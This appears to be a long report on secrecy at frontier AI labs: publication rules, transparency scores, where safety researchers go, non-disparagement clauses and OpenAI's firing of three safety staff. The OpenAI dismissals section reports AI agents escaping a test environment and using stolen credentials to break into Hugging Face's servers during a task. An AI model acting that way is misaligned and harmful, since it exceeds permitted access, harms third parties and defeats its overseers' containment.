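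DeepMind had published that kind of work before. In November 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, some of them at DeepMind, showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they could make ChatGPT repeat text it had memorized in training. They had warned OpenAI about three months earlier. If the account of the blocked paper is right, DeepMind withheld a safety finding to avoid a quarrel with a competitor, not to contain an information hazard or protect a trade secret. One blocked paper wouldn't show that DeepMind suppresses security research in general.

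According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting tides*, DeepMind replied that its rules help researchers by making clear early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. DeepMind defended the stricter process rather than denying it, so the general account is probably right. The details are less certain, since all these articles retell a single newspaper story based largely on anonymous scientists. The number of papers is weak evidence either way, because a lab could publish hundreds of minor papers a year and still hold back the few that competitors or critics would most like to read.

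A six-month delay in publishing a paper makes little difference to someone studying how neural networks learn in general, but someone checking whether a model now on sale is safe may not see the paper until after the company has replaced the model.

Google has also been slow to publish documentation for its models. It published a simplified six-page model card, a short form of system card, three weeks after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that in August 2025 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the card lacked substantive detail on external evaluations. They also objected that Google wouldn't confirm whether government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

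### Meta added a review and then cut the lab

Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had a long tradition of publishing. In *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, Huang and Weinberg cite two people familiar with the matter who said that Meta told its researchers in 2025 that their work would need an additional review before publication. Some staff complained that the change limited their scientific freedom. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, LeCun, by then Meta's best-known researcher, considered stepping down that September, though he was also reacting to Meta's choice of someone else as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group.

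The reported reason was that rivals could benefit from what FAIR published. Meta wanted its scientists to put more effort into products and less into papers, according to heise's *FAIR*. A Meta spokesperson disputed this and said "we have not prevented researchers from publishing." Both accounts could be true, because an extra review can delay or discourage papers without formally stopping any.

The effect of the new review will be hard to measure. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would cut 600 roles from its AI division, mostly at FAIR, according to EMARKETER's *Meta slashes AI research team to fast-track product rollouts*. If FAIR published fewer papers in 2026, the smaller staff could account for much of the drop.

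Meta also became more secretive about its models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, without making the design or code public. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier open-source strategy.

### The rules in late 2026

The labs keep their internal publication rules mostly private, so outsiders know them mainly from staff who talk to reporters. The most detailed accounts date from 2025. There is no public sign that DeepMind has dropped its embargo or Meta its extra review, but either could have changed its rules without announcing it.

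The available evidence from 2026 suggests that the labs have not become more open. The Information reported in June that frontier companies had moved to release less of their AI research. Demis Hassabis explained in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he was handing over the leadership of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and taking on a more advisory role. Google had also reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within a year, according to a July *Financial Times* report summarized in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is perhaps the best-known example of DeepMind's open science. Meta's research lab FAIR still existed in June, with Rob Fergus at its head, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

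### What conference papers show

Interviews with unhappy scientists can mislead, since people content with the rules have less reason to call a reporter. Counts of papers don't have this problem. The largest recent count is in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), which used one of Google's Gemini models to classify all 56,800 main-track papers at five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The model recorded whether each paper had at least one author working in industry and whether it included each of seven kinds of information that help others repeat the work, such as code, datasets and the hardware used. The researchers checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model had classified the authors' affiliations correctly in about 96%.

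The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. This is consistent with what the scientists said, but there are several reasons to be careful about treating it as confirmation.

The number of industry papers may have risen while their share fell. The five conferences published 4,695 papers in 2019 and 12,026 in 2024. If companies had contributed to 40% of the papers in 2019 and only 25% in 2024, the number of industry papers would still have grown from about 1,880 to about 3,000. For the number to fall, the share would have had to drop below 16%. Coakley and colleagues write that companies now publish fewer papers, but their evidence is a falling share.

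*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers a slightly different set of five conferences, also finds rapid growth, from about 2,445 papers in 2017 to nearly 19,800 in 2025. A lab with 300 papers at those conferences in each of those years would have gone from 12% of the total to 1.5% without becoming any more secretive.

The stricter rules also came too late to have started the decline, though they could have deepened it. The industry share peaked no later than 2021, while OpenAI published its GPT-4 report and Google first tightened its rules in 2023. The data end in 2024, so they don't cover the period after the newspaper reports about DeepMind and Meta.

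"Industry" is also a much broader category than frontier labs. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the companies with the most papers in its sample of conferences. Microsoft Research Asia leads with 612, followed by Alibaba with 544. Meta has 98 and Google 57, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. A count like this would hardly change if OpenAI stopped publishing altogether. The same study finds that papers written jointly by companies and universities have grown in both number and share since 2017 and 2018. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the falling industry share, because the two studies cover different conferences and the collaboration study's comparison is partly with the years around 2010.

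Industry papers became better documented as their share fell. From 2018 onward, they included more of the seven kinds of information than academic papers did in most of Coakley and colleagues' comparisons. Over the whole period, industry papers included more in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could be due to chance.

But academic papers still included code more often than industry papers at all five conferences in 2024. Industry papers more often explained details such as how the researchers had divided their data into training and test sets. Code is probably more useful for checking a result. In an earlier replication study that Coakley and colleagues rely on, researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone. The samples are tiny, though the gap is large.

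Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, done by people with academic habits on work that no longer gives the company an edge. If so, companies have become more selective about what they publish, not more open about their work in general, and the papers they release are the ones they can document well without giving up an advantage.

Conference counts also leave out much of what frontier labs release. Coakley and colleagues counted papers from five conferences, including NeurIPS, but excluded the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, where a paper on testing models for dangerous behavior might well appear. They also excluded journals, workshops, system cards, posts on a lab's own website and preprints that never reached a conference. Anthropic puts a good deal of its safety research on its website, so a count of conference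 papers makes it look more secretive than it is.

Counting papers also gives each one the same weight. If Google had kept the transformer paper secret, NeurIPS would have had 678 main-track papers in 2017 instead of 679.

### What the Transparency Index shows

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. Of its 100 one-point items, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two team members scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then submit corrections or new disclosures before the team finalized the scores.

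These are the scores of the five frontier labs in each edition:

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

All four labs with a score in 2024 scored lower in 2025, but the drops at Anthropic and Google are too small to mean much. The team replaced more than half of the items in 2025 and kept only nine unchanged. A score also depends on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. Giving companies a chance to respond raised scores by almost ten points on average in 2025, according to Wan and colleagues, more than either Anthropic or Google lost. Anthropic wrote its own report for the index in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to gather the information itself.

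The declines at OpenAI and Meta are harder to dismiss. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Anthropic scored higher in 2025 than in 2023, and Google scored about the same.

The industry average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, partly because four companies with low scores entered the index in 2025. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49 instead of 41, and the fall would be roughly half as large.

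The frontier labs disclose least about how they make their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. This is consistent with the GPT-4 report and Anthropic's policy on capability research. The finding doesn't depend on any comparison between years.

The index covers products, not research, so DeepMind's hundreds of papers a year earn no points unless they disclose something about Google's main model. Every item is worth one point, whether a company is reporting how much water it used in the final training run or naming the outsiders it hired to evaluate the model's risks. Only 15 of the 100 items come under the index's headings for risks and for measures against them, so a lab's total could fall a long way while its disclosures about safety stayed the same.

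### Did the labs cut back on safety papers too?

The published rules and reported restrictions should mostly reduce capability papers. Anthropic's policy explicitly covers capability research, and DeepMind's embargo applies to papers the lab considers strategic. If the labs follow these rules as described, safety papers should make up a growing share of what they publish.

The available counts of papers by topic can't confirm this. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. It classed 1,178 of the papers, or about 12%, as safety and reliability research. That figure combines companies with universities and covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether any lab published more or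 fewer safety papers after its rules changed. Delaney and Guest's count of 80 safety papers at three labs has the same limitation, and there is no matching count of capability papers.

Strauss and colleagues did find that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while problems that appear in use, such as bias, received less attention. The companies may simply have started doing more alignment research, so the shift need not come from secrecy. Either way, a steady total of safety papers could hide a decline in some kinds of safety work.

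The reports about DeepMind point to a problem that even a good count by topic would miss. Suppose a lab completes 12 safety studies and publishes all but the two in which its own model did worst. A count would show that outsiders had lost a sixth of the lab's safety research, but not that the published studies made the model look safer than the lab knew it to be.

To find out whether this happens, outsiders would need to know how many papers staff submitted for internal review and how many the lab approved, delayed or refused, with safety and capability research counted separately. A lab could publish those totals without revealing the papers' contents.

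## Where AI safety researchers go, and whether secrecy is the reason

AI researchers have been moving from universities into companies for two decades, and they publish far less once they get there. A few people have left frontier labs at least partly because of limits on what they could publish. But most of those who have publicly explained why they left gave other reasons, usually that they had lost trust in the company's leaders or feared what it was building.

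### The move into industry

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked published papers to US Census employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%.

The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while pay for the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figure leaves out unexercised stock options, so the true gap is probably wider. Universities let researchers publish, but one of these top earners would have to value that freedom, together with everything else a university offers, at about $1.5 million a year to turn industry down. Most researchers face a far smaller gap. Between 2011 and 2021, men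 in AI research earned an average of about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, though the academic average includes some low-paid PhD students.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with researchers who moved from one university to another. People who change jobs may already differ from those who stay put in ambition or in how many employers want them, so other movers make a better comparison. The study covers moves between 2004 and 2018 and allows for differences in field and age. Three years after the move, the researchers in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if they had followed the same path as those who moved between universities. They also had more than six times as many patents and earned 63% more.

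Moving to a company changes much besides a researcher's freedom to publish, so the 63% shouldn't be treated simply as the pay researchers give up to publish. A company can offer more computing power and different colleagues, doesn't require its researchers to teach, and usually has more say over what they work on. Scientists in general earn 23% more when they move to industry than when they move between universities, and many of them presumably publish less too. The rest of the AI premium probably reflects companies' strong demand for AI skills.

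The definition of industry is also very broad, covering every employer that isn't a college, university or similar school. A PhD student who has written one paper and takes an ordinary programming job counts as a researcher who moved to industry and stopped publishing. A professor who leaves for a nonprofit that publishes everything also counts as moving to industry.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, looked at a narrower group of employers, six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft). They combined conference papers with online career profiles for about 150,000 computer science researchers. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 5% worked at one of the six companies three years later and 26% had a tenure-track job. For 2020 graduates, the shares were 11% and 15%.

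Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether a publication helps someone get hired by these companies. ICLR, a leading AI conference, makes both accepted and rejected papers public, along with the reviewers' scores. Acceptance is partly luck for papers near the borderline. When NeurIPS, another AI conference, had some of its papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second group of reviewers rejected 60% of the papers the first had accepted. The researchers could therefore compare accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories.

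Among authors who didn't already work at one of the six companies, acceptance raised the chance of working there by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points by the third year, but it lasted only for men. For women at that stage, acceptance instead raised the chance of getting a tenure-track job.

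Some researchers may publish mainly to get hired by a big company rather than out of a taste for science, and they would have less reason to mind a ban on papers once they work there. A company can therefore keep its own research secret and still use papers written elsewhere to decide whom to hire.

Five years after joining one of the six companies, researchers were publishing about 46% fewer AI papers than those who had taken tenure-track jobs, and 57% fewer computer science papers overall. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result. They are cautious about this number because people hoping for a job at a top company may write unusually many papers beforehand, which would exaggerate the later drop. The researchers who joined the companies became more likely to write highly cited AI papers, so the loss of important work may be smaller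 than the drop in total papers. But they also published far fewer papers on computer security, and Miserocchi and colleagues worry that this leaves fewer independent people to check AI systems that handle sensitive data.

Both studies mostly cover the period before the strictest publication rules. Akcigit and colleagues used data on moves up to 2018. Miserocchi and colleagues tracked papers for five years after each move, and their data end in 2023, so their publishing results also cover moves no later than about 2018. Google and Facebook still let their researchers publish in those years. The six companies also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

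The large drop in papers therefore happened even though some of the biggest employers were fairly open. People who work on products have less time to write papers, and companies have less reason than universities to reward them for publishing. DeepMind's six-month embargo would be a good test of secrecy's effect if another lab with similar pay and computing power had kept its publication rules unchanged.

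### Counting safety researchers

According to an informal count from September 2025, about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same person's estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100. Some of the increase comes from organizations that the earlier count missed, but the field almost certainly grew while several frontier labs were tightening their publication rules.

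About 90 of the 600 technical researchers, or 15%, worked at four frontier labs: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. The true share could be a good deal higher, because the count relied partly on team pages and published research, and so undercounts researchers at labs that keep more of their safety work secret. Readers of the count thought the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were too low. But the count also missed many academics who work on safety without belonging to an organization that uses the word, and including them would lower the labs' share.

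The count of technical safety researchers fits a growth rate of about 21% a year, which would double their number in under four years. But a growing field can still be losing people, and if secrecy had put off one potential recruit in 20, nobody would see it in these numbers.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. In most groups, well over half reported working at an AI safety nonprofit or company. The survey doesn't show how many chose a frontier lab over an independent organization, because its categories overlap. In the most recent group, 94% counted as working at a safety organization and 100% as working at a frontier lab. Alumni with successful careers were also more likely to reply.

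The number of applicants is more informative. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, so secrecy at the labs has not stopped many people from trying to enter the field. However, many applicants may hope to work outside the labs, somewhere that lets them publish.

Some people who train in safety research end up doing capabilities research. In an earlier survey, three MATS alumni described their current work as AI capabilities, and two of them worked at Anthropic at least partly on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. Safety research loses these people whether or not they are allowed to publish.

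Labs don't regularly report how many safety researchers they hire or lose. Fortune reported in August 2024 that about half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, had left within months. OpenAI had recently gone through a fight over its leadership and a scandal about non-disparagement agreements, so we can't tell from the timing alone how many left because of publication rules.

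### The reasons people give for leaving

The clearest case of someone leaving over publication rules is Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board for six years on preparing for AGI. He left in October 2024, saying that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish and that "the constraints have become too much," as Business Insider reported. He also thought that working inside OpenAI had biased his research, a problem that freedom to publish would not have solved. In his farewell essay he accepted that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry but objected to how far OpenAI's went. OpenAI dissolved his team, and a colleague who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities left soon afterwards, seeing no place at the company for that kind of research.

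A researcher on OpenAI's economic research team left in 2025 and accused the company of suppressing unwelcome findings. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, says that anonymous insiders thought OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on AI's possible economic harms. A company spokesperson replied that the team studies both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. The dispute is about selective disclosure. A researcher willing to keep trade secrets may still object to an employer that withholds unfavorable findings while publishing favorable ones.

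DeepMind also seems to have lost some scientists over limits on publishing. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that its stricter rules had contributed to some departures, and a former researcher said that being unable to publish ruins a research career. The departures weren't specifically of safety researchers, and the motive again looks like career concerns. Researchers whose next employer will judge them by their papers have good reason to leave before the gap in their record gets too long.

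Other people left because they no longer trusted the company's leaders. In October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) recounts them at length in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, recalled that the leaders were very good at listening to everyone's concerns, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. He described the labs' strategy as a kind of moral debt, in which they gain power by building a technology they consider dangerous and justify it by the good they expect to do with that power later.

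Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. In his account, OpenAI played down the most extreme risks because it expected such large benefits, while Anthropic stressed the risks but told itself that it had to stay ahead of less responsible rivals. Both arguments led to building stronger models. His move to Anthropic is hard to explain as an attempt to escape secrecy, since Anthropic had long kept most of its capability research private.

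When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, he wrote an essay for *The Atlantic* that mainly criticized the company for rushing from one release to the next and counting on fixing problems afterwards, according to 不懂经's summary. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake shouldn't cause a disaster. Secrecy wasn't his main complaint, even though he was well placed to object if OpenAI's reports left out things he thought the public should know. He had led transparency work on the safety team and handled the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

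In a single week in February 2026, several senior people announced they were leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that their exact reasons varied but that they shared ethical concerns. Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions," as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, so his letter shouldn't be counted as evidence for or against the importance of publishing.

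Jacob Coxon, whose resignation was the most widely reported of 2026, left Anthropic because he feared the technology itself. He quit in September, four months after joining from OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives." In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), he said he had seen how quickly the systems were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them. According to 不懂经, he decided to leave after hearing Anthropic's plans for the coming year in a conversation where some people no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time.

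Coxon worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, so he shouldn't count as a safety researcher lost to secrecy. He wrote in his resignation post, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), that he had spent three years on pretraining.

Some researchers stay at the labs despite their fears about AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, said that month that he put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years above 10%.

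Nobody in these accounts says they left for more money, although researchers clearly do move between labs for money. People who leave for a better offer have no reason to write an open letter about it, and reporters have little reason to interview them. Non-disparagement agreements may also keep some people quiet about publication rules. Public explanations are therefore a poor guide to how common each motive is.

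Secrecy may also contribute to departures that researchers attribute to distrust. Suppose a researcher reports a serious problem and the company's leaders do nothing. Publishing the result might lead other scientists to take it up and put pressure on the company, but if she can't publish, she may conclude that resigning is the only way to be heard. She would probably say that she left because the leaders ignored her, even though the publication policy also contributed to her decision. None of the people described here has clearly given such an account, so this is only a possibility.

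### Why people join closed labs anyway

Frontier labs can offer researchers a lot in return for secrecy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Top researchers can also boast about their work and criticize rivals on X with few restrictions. These posts can bring recognition without explaining how to repeat the work, so they suit researchers who publish to get noticed better than those who want others to use their results.

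Researchers also gain influence over what the company does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers, though OpenAI said its policy positions came mainly from what it was seeing in its own technology. This influence seems to have limits, since OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Still, a safety researcher could reasonably think that changing one lab's policy is worth more than publishing several papers.

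An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies must prioritize safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This is only one investor's opinion, but because it doesn't mention publishing, it suggests that acting on safety researchers' advice might do more to keep them than letting them publish.

Some safety work is also very hard to do outside frontier labs. A researcher who wants to know when in training a model starts to cheat on its tasks may need copies of the model saved throughout the process. A university team usually has to work with the finished model, or with a weaker one whose weights are public.

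For others, the mission matters more than their own work. According to 不懂经, Coxon told *New York Magazine* that Anthropic's staff call themselves "ants" and will quickly move to a lower-status job that interests them less if the company needs it. People who would give up interesting work for the mission would probably give up publishing too. Coxon also described staying at a lab as a way of coping with powerlessness, since someone who can watch the next model being trained at least feels involved.

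Safety researchers may care about publishing even though the labs recruit them successfully. Anthropic had the largest safety team of any frontier lab in the 2025 count, and it publishes a lot of safety research while withholding capability research. Its safety staff may have joined because they didn't mind secrecy, or because they expected to be exempt from most of it. Recruiting at a lab that kept all its safety research secret would be a much better test of whether secrecy deters them.

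### Employers that promise openness

Universities are the largest employers that let AI researchers publish, but Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and early 2020s. Others work in industry while keeping their university jobs. The share of academics holding more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, a figure that probably misses much consulting. A professor who spends a day a week at a company may keep publishing but may also have to keep secrets from colleagues.

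Some smaller organizations make openness part of their purpose. EleutherAI, a nonprofit, releases its models along with their code and data. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds public tools for studying how AI models behave. In the 2025 count, EleutherAI had about five full-time safety researchers and Transluce about 15. Together that is half of Anthropic's 40, so they can't absorb many people who refuse to work in secret. We can't judge how attractive openness is from their size, because they may have many more good applicants than they can afford to hire.

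Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He said that companies shouldn't grade their own homework, according to 不懂经. People who work for an auditor are independent of the labs, but they may not be free to publish everything they learn, because a lab may demand confidentiality in return for access. Someone who leaves a lab in order to publish may therefore have to choose again between access to a lab's information and the freedom to write about it.

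Andy Konwinski wants academics to publish openly instead of joining Big Tech. He could test the appeal of openness by recording how many of his recruits turned down an offer from a frontier lab and what they gave up by doing so. A count of all recruits would not separate these people from those who had no such offer.

### Has secrecy cost the field researchers, or moved them?

There is good evidence that secrecy has driven some individuals out of labs, but little evidence that it has shrunk the field of safety research. Brundage is the clearest case, and he still works on AI safety. The field has grown, and training programs turn away most of their applicants. Secrecy could have caused a large loss only if it discouraged many people from ever joining the field.

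Researchers who reject a lab's offer because of its publication policy, or never apply, are very hard to find because they have no resignation to announce. MATS could look for them by asking its alumni which offers they turned down, why, and where they went instead. The case that secrecy drives talent out of safety research would be much stronger if many had turned down frontier labs over publishing and then left the field. If most had gone to universities or nonprofits, secrecy would have shifted talent to places where outsiders can see more of the work.

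More AI researchers overall move into companies than out of them, and higher pay and better access to models and computing power explain this more easily than secrecy does. But secrecy limits what outsiders learn from researchers who have moved. Suppose a lab employs 40 safety researchers who would each publish two papers a year, and its rules hold back a quarter of those papers. Outsiders lose 20 papers a year, as many as if ten of the researchers had quit the field.

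## What lab employees may tell outsiders

When a lab holds back a paper, outsiders can still learn the result if an employee tells them. Since 2024, employees at several labs have gained more freedom to criticize their employers in public. But an employee who gives confidential test results to a journalist or outside scientist still has very little legal protection.

### Four reasons employees keep quiet

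Nearly every lab employee has a duty of confidentiality. It bars an engineer from taking a training method to a competitor, and it protects customers' data and the details of the lab's security. It also covers the results of tests in which the lab's model behaved badly.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when the critic reveals no secrets. Companies often use one to settle a dispute and keep both sides from continuing it in public. A former employee who says only that a lab takes too many risks could break such a clause without breaching confidentiality. A lab could therefore drop all its non-disparagement clauses without giving up any trade secrets. People often confuse these clauses with non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, for example, uses "NDA" for a ban on criticism.

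Many companies also require staff to get approval before they publish a paper or talk to a reporter. A reviewer may catch a trade secret that the author overlooked, or instructions that would help someone misuse a model. But the reviewer can also block work because it embarrasses the company. Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google, said the company fired her after rejecting a paper that questioned a technology central to its search engine. Fortune (2020) reported that Google said she had resigned.

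Fear of reprisal can keep employees quiet even where the written rules are permissive. A little fear may make them check a document more carefully before sending it, but too much stops them from having useful conversations. If a researcher with $2 million in unvested stock sees a 2% chance of losing it over a borderline conversation with an outsider, the expected loss is $40,000. Vague rules make this worse because more conversations look borderline.

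### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, refused to sign and said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

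Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises.

The next month 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Six of them signed anonymously. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reports that they wrote that AI companies have a great deal of unpublished information about what their models can and can't do, and that nobody could rely on the companies to share it voluntarily. They thought ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mostly covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

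The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted staff to be free to raise concerns publicly if they protected trade secrets. Their most ambitious request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company has some reason to refuse, since an employee could wrongly conclude that the other channels had failed, or publish something more dangerous than the problem it exposed.

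Labs have made the clearest progress on non-disparagement clauses. Besides OpenAI's changes, Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy not to use these clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI also published its internal policy on raising concerns.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The *Washington Post* reported in November 2026 that some DeepMind employees in Britain had contracts that banned them from criticizing the company for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left that October over Google's military AI work and told the BBC she would ignore the ban. Other employees then checked their contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the issue.

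Google told staff that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees. It has also removed the post-employment ban from new contracts, but old contracts still contain it, and nobody outside the company knows how many people they cover. One employee told the *Post* that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

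If Google doesn't intend to use the clause, it would lose almost nothing by releasing people from it in writing. A verbal assurance protects employees less, because a later executive could reverse it.

The clause hasn't made extinction risk a forbidden subject at DeepMind. In 2025, the lab published a 145-page paper that discussed severe harm from AGI but did not specify how AGI might cause human extinction (Fortune, 2025). Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026, a former DeepMind researcher publicly warned that AI could "kill all humans" (CNA, 2026).

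But a ban on criticizing Google mainly deters employees from accusing it of handling AI badly, not from warning about AI in general. Ibrahim's freedom to discuss extinction is also weak evidence of what a junior researcher can say without permission.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information for a task. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

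On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The story concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

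The three replied on October 8 with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. The next day OpenAI said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) carried both statements. OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company didn't describe the violations or connect them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

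The researchers gave three different accounts of why they were dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow their reasoning well enough to spot trouble. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni said he believed that OpenAI had fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

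Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

All three also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. They said rumors were circulating about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

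Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, that OpenAI itself had brought in METR, and that Korbak's job included talking to METR. They also agree that OpenAI's stated objection is to how the three handled information. The public doesn't know what information was involved, which rules OpenAI thinks they broke, or whether other employees did similar things without losing their jobs.

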